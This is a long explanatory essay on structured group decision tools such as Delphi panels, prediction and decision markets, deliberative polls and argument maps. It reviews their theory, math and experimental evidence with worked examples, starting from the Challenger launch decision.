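# What structured group decision tools have achieved, and what AI deliberation aids can learn from them

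## The tools and how to tell whether they work

Structured group decision tools are procedures and software that control how group members give their views, learn each other's views and reach a joint answer. The main kinds are the Delphi method and its relatives, prediction markets, deliberative polls, argument maps and groupware (software for people who work together). Most date from the decades after 1950. Governments, companies and researchers have used them to forecast technology and elections, plan public services and consult citizens. More recently, developers have built AI deliberation aids, which help a group inform itself, discuss, summarise, forecast or decide.

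### How a meeting goes wrong

The inventors of these tools wanted to avoid decisions like the one to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. They feared that the cold would harden the O-rings in the booster joints and make them seal too slowly. Forecasters expected about 26 degrees at launch time. NASA managers objected, and one said he was appalled. The Thiokol staff then left the call to confer privately for about half an hour.

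Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later described that caucus to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, opened it by saying that a management decision was necessary. About ten engineers were present. Boisjoly and one colleague kept arguing against launching, using a sketch and photographs, and as he remembered, nobody else spoke. Mason then asked the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without polling Boisjoly, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members.

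Mason's opening words worked as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust their later judgments too little. Most of the engineers deferred to rank. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never learned of the engineers' objections, because a manager below them decided not to report them. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched had they known all the facts. Mason and the vice president of engineering, however, remembered an unemotional discussion of the facts, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. One case, pieced together from testimony, cannot show which of these faults mattered most or how common they are.

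Psychologists call the general problem process loss. In Ivan Steiner's equation, a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity, given what the members bring, minus its process losses. Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don't Work*, recalled being surprised as a student that the equation had no term for gains from working together, but he found no reason in the evidence to add one. When researchers compared teams that talked with people who worked apart and had their output combined afterwards, the people working apart usually did better. In Hackman's own study of 33 working groups, from airline crews to top management teams, probably four were effective. He still thought gains were possible, because the few good teams he saw could be very good.

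### Five families of tools

In 1953, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation introduced the central device of the Delphi method, repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. Panel members answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again; the average or median of the last round is the group's judgment. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they wrote that the purpose was to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969) listed three problems the method should reduce: the influence of dominant individuals, "noise" (talk that serves personal or group interests rather than the problem), and pressure to conform. The rounds can also bring out knowledge that only some members have. Dick explained in *Delphi face to face* (2000) that members who are unsure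 drift towards the majority, while those with good grounds for an unusual answer have a motive to explain their reasons.

In a nominal group technique meeting, members write down ideas or estimates alone, discuss them in turn, then rate them privately. Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the technique in 1968 for social planning, according to SSWM, an online toolbox for water and sanitation planners. It mainly offsets differences in status and talkativeness, which is why the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture's *The Nominal Group Technique* recommends it for groups of strangers.

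In a prediction market, people trade contracts instead of talking. A contract pays, say, one dollar if a candidate wins, so a price of 67 cents can be read as a 67 per cent chance. People bet on American elections as early as George Washington's, but the best-known modern market began in 1988, after Jesse Jackson won Michigan's Democratic contest and the polls had failed to predict it. According to the University of Iowa's *Iowa Electronic Markets lets traders sell futures on election candidates* (2016), the economists Robert Forsythe, Forrest Nelson and George Neumann set it up to find an alternative to polling. Prediction markets are meant to stop groups losing information because people stay silent. Traders who know something can profit by acting on it, whatever their rank, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice*, also stressed that markets reward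 honesty and the search for new information. Prediction polls have the same aim but involve no trading. Forecasters state probabilities directly, organisers score them for accuracy, and a formula combines the forecasts.

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Ordinary polls record what people say when they have hardly thought about a question, and Fishkin wanted to know what they would think under better conditions. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings, small-group discussions and access to experts, and then survey them again. Random sampling helps prevent activists from filling the room, the briefings help participants understand the issue, and moderators help keep the most vocal people from dominating the discussion.

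Argument maps link claims to the reasons for and against them. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore drew charts of trial evidence in 1913, and around 1970 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Werner Kunz devised a way to record the issues, positions and arguments in planning disputes. The maps are meant to keep objections from getting lost or going unanswered, as happens in unstructured talk. On LessWrong, a discussion site that keeps a long list of such tools, one contributor wished for software that would stop online arguments from repeating the same points.

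Groupware goes back to Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated shared on-screen editing in 1968. Group support systems are the type of groupware aimed most directly at meetings. Jay Nunamaker and colleagues at the University of Arizona built some of the first in the 1980s, in rooms where each participant had a networked computer. Everyone can type at once, so nobody forgets an idea while waiting to speak, and anonymity reduces the fear of looking foolish.

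### Yardsticks

"Does it work?" has at least seven meanings in this literature.

| Yardstick | What researchers measure | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Distance between the group's answer and a known outcome | Many decisions have no correct answer to check |
| Rated quality | Experts' marks for the decision or plan | The experts may share the group's blind spots |
| Change of opinion | Shift in participants' views, against a control group | A shift need not be an improvement |
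| Equality of participation | How evenly members share the talking | Equal talk can be equally uninformed |
| Satisfaction | Members' own ratings of the process | People can enjoy a meeting that decides badly |
| Continued use | Whether the group keeps the tool after the trial | Cost, habit and politics also count |
| Effect on the decision | Whether those in power chose differently | Nobody sees the choice they would otherwise have made |

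A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice on difficult drugs and medical devices from expert committees, whose members used to vote aloud, one after another. Since 1 August 2007 they have voted simultaneously, by pressing buttons. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from before and after the change. Unanimous votes fell from about 45 per cent to 26 per cent, so an organiser who wanted consensus would consider the change a failure. But members shared the talking more equally and covered a wider range of topics. Of the 70 drugs that the committees recommended under the old voting method and the FDA approved, 6 later left the market over safety or efficacy, compared with 5 of 145 under the new method. The committees recommended about the same share of drugs as before, so they had not simply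 become stricter.

This evidence is only suggestive. There were just eleven withdrawals, and the newer drugs had been on the market for fewer years, so problems had less time to surface. Every committee made the switch on the same day, so there was no control group. In its guidance on voting, the FDA also encouraged chairs to generate a robust discussion and ask all members for their views before the vote, which might have broadened the discussions even without the buttons.

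Researchers also disagree on how much the old practice of voting in turn mattered. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn were actually herd votes. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers split votes on one device panel and reports that, under both voting rules, members who spoke later were more often in the minority, which is the opposite of what simple copying would produce.

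A tool can also improve a group's output without improving the organisation around it. The US National Academies questioned the common assumption that one leads to the other, citing the productivity paradox, the puzzle that large investments in technology often failed to show up as higher productivity.

### Compared with what?

Suppose five people estimate next year's sales, which turn out to be 100. Their individual estimates are 70, 90, 96, 120 and 139. They would have settled on 85 after an ordinary discussion, but with a structured tool they settle on 92, which is 8 off.

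| Comparator | Answer | Error | Verdict on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely talking group | 85 | 15 | Better |
| Average of the independent estimates | 103 | 3 | Worse |
| Best member | 96 | 4 | Worse |
| "No change" from last year | 98 | 2 | Worse |

This tool could count as a success or a waste of time, depending on what it is compared with. The average of members' independent judgments is usually the fairest comparison, because it takes almost no effort and requires no discussion. But averaging doesn't remove errors that members share. The best member is a demanding comparison, since groups seldom know in advance who that will be. Comparing the tool with a rule such as "no change" matters most in forecasting, where things often stay the same.

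Real reviews show the same dependence on what a tool is compared with. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted five studies in which Delphi panels beat freely talking groups and one in which they lost, with one or two ties. Delphi beat the plain average of individual estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two, but only five of the 12 wins were clear and significant. Rowe and Wright judged Delphi "substantially" more accurate than talking groups and only "somewhat" more accurate than averages. Talking groups are easy to beat. Dalkey reported that discussion, more often than not, left groups less accurate than the median of estimates made without it. Some studies compared Delphi with panels whose members answered several times without seeing anyone else's answers. In those studies, Delphi's feedback looked superfluous or even harmful, though it mostly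 consisted of averages without reasons.

Markets raise the same issue. The Iowa market came closer to the result than 74 per cent of nearly 1,000 polls taken in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. However, a poll measures how people would vote today, while the market price forecasts the result on election day. Beating raw polls is therefore easier than beating a good forecast made from polls.

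### Two measures used throughout

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, o the outcome and N the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who forecasts 0.8 for ten events, eight of which happen, averages 0.16, while someone who always forecasts 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens.

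Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If only one event in ten happens, a person who knows only that rate and always answers 0.1 will score 0.09, which looks like skill. Some studies also use a version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", giving a range from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, this exactly doubles the score, so the 0.04 above becomes 0.08, and always guessing 0.5 scores 0.5.

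For outcomes such as ratings or opinions, researchers often report a standardised effect size called Cohen's d. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual scores. By rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory shows what follows from given assumptions. For example, Wolfers and Zitzewitz proved that a market price equals the traders' average belief if the traders have a certain attitude to risk and the richer ones do not hold systematically different beliefs. Finding out whether real traders meet these conditions requires observing them.

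Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher randomly assigns people to use the tool or not, but the setting is artificial. Rowe and Wright complained that the participants in Delphi experiments were mostly students answering almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. People who know nothing about a question have little reason to keep their first answer and little to teach one another, so these experiments may underestimate how well a method meant for experts works.

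Forecasting tournaments score everyone's predictions of real events by the same rule. They provide the best evidence on accuracy, but only for questions that resolve before the tournament ends, and they cannot score a choice between values or a policy that nobody tried. Field experiments with control groups can separate the effect of taking part from the effect of news that reached everyone, but most test several components together. If opinions change after a weekend of briefings, sessions with experts and small-group discussion, the comparison does not show which component changed them.

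Only records of daily use can show whether people keep using a tool when nobody is studying them, but these records are also the easiest evidence to misread. Xerox plants with work teams were reportedly 30 per cent more productive than conventional ones. Hackman trusted such figures but doubted that they showed the effect of teams, since the plants also differed in technology, labour markets and managers. Introducing any new system also makes managers examine how the work is done and fix old faults, so almost any harmless change will seem to help for a while. Random assignment would settle the question, but Hackman thought that few managers with work to finish would accept it, and that a firm that did would be so unusual that its results might not hold anywhere else.

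## What theory predicts about averaging, betting and discussion

Averaging people's separate estimates is hard to beat, even for a meeting of experts, and a short piece of algebra explains why.

### What averaging does to errors

Call the true value θ, person i's estimate xᵢ and the group's average x̄. Each person's error has two parts:

xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ)

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term drops out, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging gives:

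(x̄ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

So the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. Scott Page, a social scientist, called this the diversity prediction theorem in *The Difference* (2007). Here are three people estimating a quantity whose true value is 100:

| Person | Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
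|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 400 | 625 |
| Ben | 110 | 100 | 25 |
| Carla | 125 | 625 | 400 |
| Average | 105 | 375 | 350 |

The crowd's squared error is 375 − 350 = 25, which is lower than even Ben's. The identity requires no assumptions about the people or the question, so no experiment could refute it. It also holds for Brier scores, where the estimates are probabilities.

It guarantees only that the crowd's squared error is no larger than the average squared error of its members, so the crowd can still do worse than its best member. Had the three people said 120, 130 and 140, the crowd's squared error would have been 900, compared with 400 for the best of them. More diversity doesn't always help either. If Ana had said 50 instead of 80, diversity would have tripled to 1,050, but the average individual error would have risen to 1,075, leaving the crowd's error unchanged.

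The identity also shows how discussion can seem to help without improving the group's answer. If the three people talk and each moves halfway towards 105, each ends up closer to the truth, and their average squared error drops from 375 to 112.5. But the group's answer is still 105. Anyone testing a method like Delphi, in which answers tend to converge between rounds, therefore has to check whether the average itself moved towards the truth.

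How much a bigger group helps depends on how similar its members' errors are. Assume that each judge's error averages zero and has variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

Var(x̄) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ten judges and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.55σ². Two independent judges would do slightly better, at 0.5σ². Adding more correlated judges barely helps, because the first term, ρ, does not shrink as n grows.

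| Number of judges | Worth in independent judges, ρ = 0.1 | Worth in independent judges, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

People who read the same reports make correlated errors, as do AI systems trained on similar data. The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the judges have no bias in common. If they share a bias of B, averaging leaves all of B² in the squared error. Experiments can test whether adding a judge who thinks differently improves the average more than adding one who thinks like the others, when both are equally accurate alone.

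### A market that always has someone to trade with

A plain average gives everyone equal weight, regardless of how much they know. In a prediction market, people who know more can bet more, but an ordinary market needs a buyer and a seller at the same time. An obscure question inside a company may attract neither. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a program that is always available to trade. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes market scoring rules, which work as an automated market maker when many people trade and as a simple scoring rule when hardly anyone does.

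The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. Each "yes" share pays 1 if the event happens, and each "no" share pays 1 if it does not. If traders have bought q₁ "yes" shares and q₂ "no" shares so far, the program computes a cost function:

C(q₁, q₂) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The current price of a "yes" share is

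p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

and can be read as the market's probability. The sponsor chooses b, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price.

If b = 100 and nobody has traded, the price is 0.50 and C = 100 × ln 2 ≈ 69.3. A trader who believes the probability is 0.60 wants to move the price to 0.60. This requires e^(q₁/100) = 1.5, so she buys 100 × ln 1.5 ≈ 40.5 shares. C rises to 100 × ln 2.5 ≈ 91.6, so she pays about 22.3. If the event happens, she gains about 18.2. If it doesn't, she loses the 22.3. By her own estimate, her expected profit is 0.6 × 40.5 − 22.3 ≈ 2.0.

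She cannot do better by exaggerating. If she pushed the price on to 0.70, she would expect a small loss of about 0.2, and if she stopped at 0.55, she would expect to earn only 1.5. In effect, she receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced.

The sponsor pays for all this, and in the worst case loses b × ln 2, here about 69.3, if traders push the price close to 1 and the event happens. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, pointed out that this limit does not depend on the number of traders, because each is paid only for improving on the previous forecast. With b = 10 the sponsor would risk only 6.9, but anyone with 2.2 to spend could move the price from 0.50 to 0.60.

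The guarantee of honesty covers traders who don't mind risk, have no stake in the outcome outside the market, and trade only once. Someone who plans to trade again might mislead the others and then profit from their mistakes. Reading the price as the average belief requires further assumptions, which Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, called restrictive. Hanson's main practical claim is that his rule should do better when there is little trading. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, tested this in a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The logarithmic rule produced more accurate forecasts than an ordinary market in which traders had to find someone to trade with, especially on questions that attracted few traders.

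### Markets that give advice

Because a forecast alone doesn't tell anyone what to do, Hanson proposed decision markets, which price an outcome separately for each option. For example, one contract might pay $1 if a company replaces its chief executive and its profits rise, and another might pay $1 if it keeps its chief executive and its profits rise. The market refunds all bets tied to the option the company rejects.

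Ordinary contracts can yield the same number. In an example from Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, if a contract on "troops move and war follows" costs 6 cents and one on "troops move" costs 20 cents, the implied chance of war given the move is 6/20, or 30 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) made a rougher estimate from a day's news in Maine. The probability that the Democratic candidate Graham Platner would drop out rose from 9 to 96 per cent, while the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54 to 63 per cent. Dividing the 9-point rise in the Democrats' chance by the 0.87 rise in the probability of his leaving suggests that his staying in lowered the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This assumes that the news affected the Democrats' chances only by making him more likely to leave.

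Hanson called the most ambitious version futarchy. Voters would decide what to aim for, and the government would adopt whichever policies market prices indicated would achieve it.

Refunding bets on the option that isn't chosen creates an incentive to lie. Chen and colleagues imagined a manager using a market to decide which of two developers to hire. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B 80 per cent, but an expert knows that A's chance is really 70 per cent. If the manager hires B, the expert earns nothing, because B's price was already right. He can instead bet against B until its price falls below 70 per cent, so that the manager hires A. He can then profit from his bet on A, while the market refunds his misleading bet on B.

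Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can strictly reward honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen, including the ones that look worst. The sponsor must also divide the payoffs by that chance. *Replication Markets* (2020) applied this to bets on whether scientific results would hold up in a repeat study. If organisers can afford to repeat only a random 5 per cent of the studies, they multiply the payoffs on those by 20. The sponsor's possible loss grows without limit as it comes closer to always picking the best option.

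In practice, the temptation to manipulate prices may be weaker than the theorem suggests. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017), online workers traded on two urns, each containing either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100, to help someone choose which urn to draw from. Participants who traded alone did manipulate prices when the higher price settled the choice. Manipulation disappeared when there was a second trader, since neither could count on making the last trade. Choosing the urn at random some of the time, the remedy theorists propose, led to more wrong choices. However, the conditions favored honest trading, because both traders knew what was in the urns, the average payment was about $2.50, and no one had any outside reason to prefer one urn.

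### Is a conditional price an effect?

The other objection would apply even if every trader were honest. A conditional price estimates how things will turn out if an option is chosen, but a decision-maker wants to know what choosing it would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this point in 2015, and the blogger Dynomight restated it more forcefully in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner, and trials suggest that vitamin D pills do little. Similarly, dismissing a chief executive could be associated with a falling share price because only a hostile or desperate board would do it, even if the dismissal itself helped the company.

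Dynomight's best example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. People bet on each coin landing heads, and the organiser flips whichever has the higher price when trading closes and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is slightly better, but traders should pay more for B. They win if B always lands heads, and if they learn before trading closes that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

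A user of Manifold, a play-money betting site, ran this market, with B's nature to be revealed a day before the close. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts, traders bid B up to 90 per cent. That newsletter considered the set-up as artificial as a gerrymandered election, and the eventual choice was safe anyway, because by closing time everyone knew what B was. (In another Manifold trial, prices chose the moves in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors. The market won 4–3, which is about what luck would produce.)

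Dynomight then described a variant that damages the decision too. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes without warning and a 1 in 30 chance that B's nature comes out. Either event is equally likely to come first, so for a trader who doesn't mind risk, B's price U satisfies

U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41U)

where 0.41U is the refund. The solution is about 0.74. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B, although its chance of heads is 59 per cent. This would happen even if A's chance were 70 per cent.

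Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, conceded that prices are badly biased in both cases. He blamed new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. His remedies are to announce the time of the decision, decide straight after measuring the price, and let insiders trade so that the price reflects what they know. If the time is uncertain, the market should offer "wait" as a third option at every step. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that harmful distortions are rare overall, and suggested randomly rejecting 5 per cent of the proposals that would otherwise pass.

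The advice about timing answers the coin examples. It works less well for a government that asks a market for advice and then decides using secret intelligence, which is how most governments would want to use one. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that letting the market decide would not help either. Its example is a proposal for a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would waste half a billion dollars. If traders believe that only a thriving country would approve it, they will take approval as a sign that the country is doing well.

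In a made-up example of this, good and bad times are equally likely, and welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad. The bull lowers welfare by 5. If the market approves the bull in 80 per cent of good times and 20 per cent of bad ones, expected welfare is 85 given approval and 60 given rejection, so the bull looks 25 points better than no bull even though it lowers welfare. Overriding the market with a coin flip 5 per cent of the time would only shrink the gap to 23.5 points.

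The argument's weak point is that it assumes the 80 and the 20. If approval always has the higher price, the market will approve the bull in bad times as well, and approval will no longer be evidence about the economy. A commenter on Dynomight's post made the related point that bidding up a doubtful option costs little only while it is unlikely to win. So the article shows that the bias could persist when the market makes the decision, but not that this would be normal.

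Randomising can work if the payoffs change too. Chen and colleagues propose multiplying them so that each option counts, on average, as if someone had tried it every time, which removes both the selection problem and the incentive to lie. Hanson's 5 per cent rule alone doesn't do this, and a reader of his post asked whether bets would have to depend on the decision having been random. Hanson has shown that careful design can avoid the worst distortions, but his critics are right that a conditional price deserves no more trust than a correlation until someone has shown how the decision was made. Laboratory markets could settle much of what remains in dispute, since experimenters can fix the true effect of each option in advance and compare it with the price at the moment of decision.

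### When people hear each other first

Averages and markets combine what people privately know. In a meeting, members hear earlier speakers before committing to a view, so the group can lose information even if everyone is rational and sincere. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this process an informational cascade in 1992, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

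Suppose people decide in turn whether a project is sound. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. The first person follows her clue. The second follows his own, even if it contradicts hers. If the first two agree, the third should join them whatever his own clue is, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from his verdict and should also join, as should everyone after.

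The first two clues are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again. A cascade is therefore wrong one time in five, no matter how many people are in the queue. If eleven people with the same clues voted secretly, their majority would be wrong about 12 per cent of the time, and that error rate would keep falling as more people voted.

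This result depends on people hearing only each other's verdicts. If earlier speakers gave probabilities or explained their reasons, later speakers could recover their clues. The result also assumes that people weigh their own evidence no more heavily than anyone else's, but real experts may give their own more weight. Newham and Midjord's low estimate of herding on FDA panels suggests that full cascades are less common there than the model predicts. The obvious test is to have some groups write down their answers before anyone speaks, as in the nominal group technique, and have members of other groups answer aloud in turn.

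### Majorities that contradict themselves

Secret votes have a problem of their own when a decision rests on several judgments. A committee agrees that it should approve a drug only if the drug works and its side effects are acceptable:

| Member | Does it work? | Are the side effects acceptable? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
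| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no rule, majority voting or otherwise, can accept every consistent set of yes-or-no judgments, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike and still always produce a consistent and complete set of answers.

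A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. The committee could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote only on the conclusion and give no joint reasons. Suppose that each of three members is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, independently. When the drug deserves approval, the committee decides correctly 61 per cent of the time if it votes on the premises and 49 per cent if it votes on the conclusion. When just one premise is true and the committee should reject the drug, the figures are 83 and 89 per cent. So the choice of procedure depends on whether it would be worse to reject a good drug or approve a bad one. Experiments can show how often real groups run into the problem and whether talking first makes it rarer, though they can't overturn the theorem. The problem also matters for argument maps, since users who vote on every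 box may, as a group, endorse all the reasons for a proposal and still reject it.

### What talking can add

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning is suited to discussion, which so far has looked mainly like a source of error. Their argumentative theory holds that people evolved the ability to reason in order to persuade others and to judge what others tell them. This would explain why people thinking alone easily find reasons for what they already believe. They are much more demanding with other people's arguments, so a group whose members disagree can divide the work, with each side building its own case and testing the other's.

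Their favourite evidence is a puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About one person in ten solves it alone, but most groups that discuss it find the answer. They could not do so by averaging their private answers or taking a majority vote, since most of those answers are wrong. A group needs one member who works out the answer and others who recognise that it is right once they hear the explanation.

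That last condition limits the result. A logical proof can convince people who began with the wrong answer, but few arguments about next year's sales are as decisive. The theory also requires real disagreement. When members start on the same side, they may only give each other more reasons for their view and become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore based a defence of democracy on a related idea in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She drew on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which problem-solvers work in relay, each improving the solution until they get stuck and then passing it on. The best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, so a random group of varied and reasonably able people can do better than a group of the top performers. Landemore concluded that including more people is a good way to get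 varied thinking when nobody knows in advance which skills a political problem will need.

The model assumes that for every imperfect solution, someone in the pool can improve it, and that everyone recognises an improvement. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that assumptions like these make the theorem almost trivial. The second assumption also fits politics poorly, because people often disagree about what counts as better.

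The arguments for averaging and for discussion are partly compatible, because they make different predictions for different kinds of question. Discussion should win easily on puzzles like Wason's, but it should add little to numerical estimates unless some members know things that the others don't and mention them. Experimenters can test this by recording everyone's private answer before a discussion and comparing the group's final answer with the average or majority of the private ones.

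## Experiments on the Delphi method

Members of a Delphi panel answer privately in the first round, so researchers can test Delphi against plain averaging by comparing the average of that round with the average of the last.

### One panel, round by round

Suppose a city asks five people how many months it will take to build a new rail line. The true answer, which nobody knows yet, is 40.

| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
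|---|---|---|---|
| Site manager | 20 | 26 | 28 |
| Economist | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| Planner | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| Engineer | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| Permit lawyer | 60 | 52 | 50 |
| Median | 30 | 34 | 36 |

Rowe and Wright listed four features that define a Delphi: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. Anonymity means that the panellists fill in questionnaires and never learn who gave which number. In a panel of five, for example, the others can't tell whether a figure came from a junior lawyer or from the site manager who is everyone's boss. Iteration gives these five three chances to answer, so they can change their minds without losing face.

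Between rounds, the organiser sends the panellists controlled feedback. After round 1 this consists of the median (30 months), the range covering the middle half of the answers (24 to 36) and the reasons given by anyone outside that range. The site manager writes that the last line opened early. The lawyer writes that tunnelling permits have lately taken two years. The planner did not know this, so she raises her estimate. Aggregation then combines the last round's answers into a group answer by formula. The organiser reports the median, 36, although the estimates still span 22 months and the panellists have not agreed on an answer.

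The group's answer would have stayed at 30 if everyone had merely moved towards the first median because, as Dalkey pointed out, a median changes only if someone's estimate crosses it.

The classical Delphi method begins with an open round in which panellists say which issues matter. Experimenters skip this round, and many also leave out the written reasons for panellists' answers.

### The RAND experiments

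Dalkey and Helmer first used the method to estimate how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their seven experts, four of them economists, began with estimates between 50 and 5,000 and ended between 167 and 360. Nobody could check the answer, so this convergence does not show that the estimates became more accurate.

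In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues switched to questions with known answers. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After the students saw the median and middle range of the answers, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. In each of the eleven groups, at least as many medians improved as worsened. But the gains were modest, and the answers converged much faster than their accuracy improved.

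Dalkey also compared Delphi with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered 20 questions, half by Delphi and half by discussion. The discussions were fairly disciplined. Each group picked a leader at random, listed what its members knew, worked out several routes to an answer and compared them. Delphi was closer on 13 questions and discussion on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people went through a Delphi round, which improved the median answer on eight questions and worsened it on four. They then discussed the questions in twos and threes, which improved nine medians and worsened eight.

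The most lopsided result came from a study by Campbell, which Dalkey summarised. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi panels did better on 13, and groups that could work however they liked did better on two. When Campbell then had the groups meet, discussion worsened the Delphi panels' answers in seven of nine cases but improved the other groups' answers in six of nine. Perhaps discussion helps people who have not yet exchanged what they know, though 18 cases are too few to establish that.

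Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, tested whether almanac questions had given a misleading picture of how well Delphi works. They asked eight groups of about 20 students and graduates to predict near-future events. On the 32 predictions they could check, Delphi worked at least as well as it had on almanac questions.

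### What a count of wins leaves out

The most quoted figures on Delphi come from Rowe and Wright's review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi beat plain averages 12 times and lost twice, and it beat discussion groups five times and lost once. The review found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures.

If the methods were equally good and each study were a coin toss, Delphi would beat averages in 12 or more of 14 studies less than one time in 100. It would beat talking groups in five or more of six studies about one time in nine. Luck could therefore explain Delphi's lead over talking groups more easily than its lead over averages, although Rowe and Wright considered the lead over talking groups larger.

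A count of studies, however, gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one and leaves out unpublished experiments. It may also include the same data twice. Rowe and Wright suspected that two of the five statistically significant wins over averages, both from the same research team, relied on the same data.

The individual studies are more informative than the counts. Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi panels got better over the rounds at predicting when something would happen, but not whether it would. In one of the ties, Sniezek had given all the panellists the same information, so they had nothing to teach one another. In a study by Gustafson and colleagues, one of the losses, panels became less accurate on seven of eight items. Rowe and Wright conceded that, on a harsh reading, these researchers had tested different techniques under a single name. *Introduction to Paper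 and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999), published alongside the review, reported that few studies had checked Delphi's accuracy and that descriptions of those studies often omitted the study conditions.

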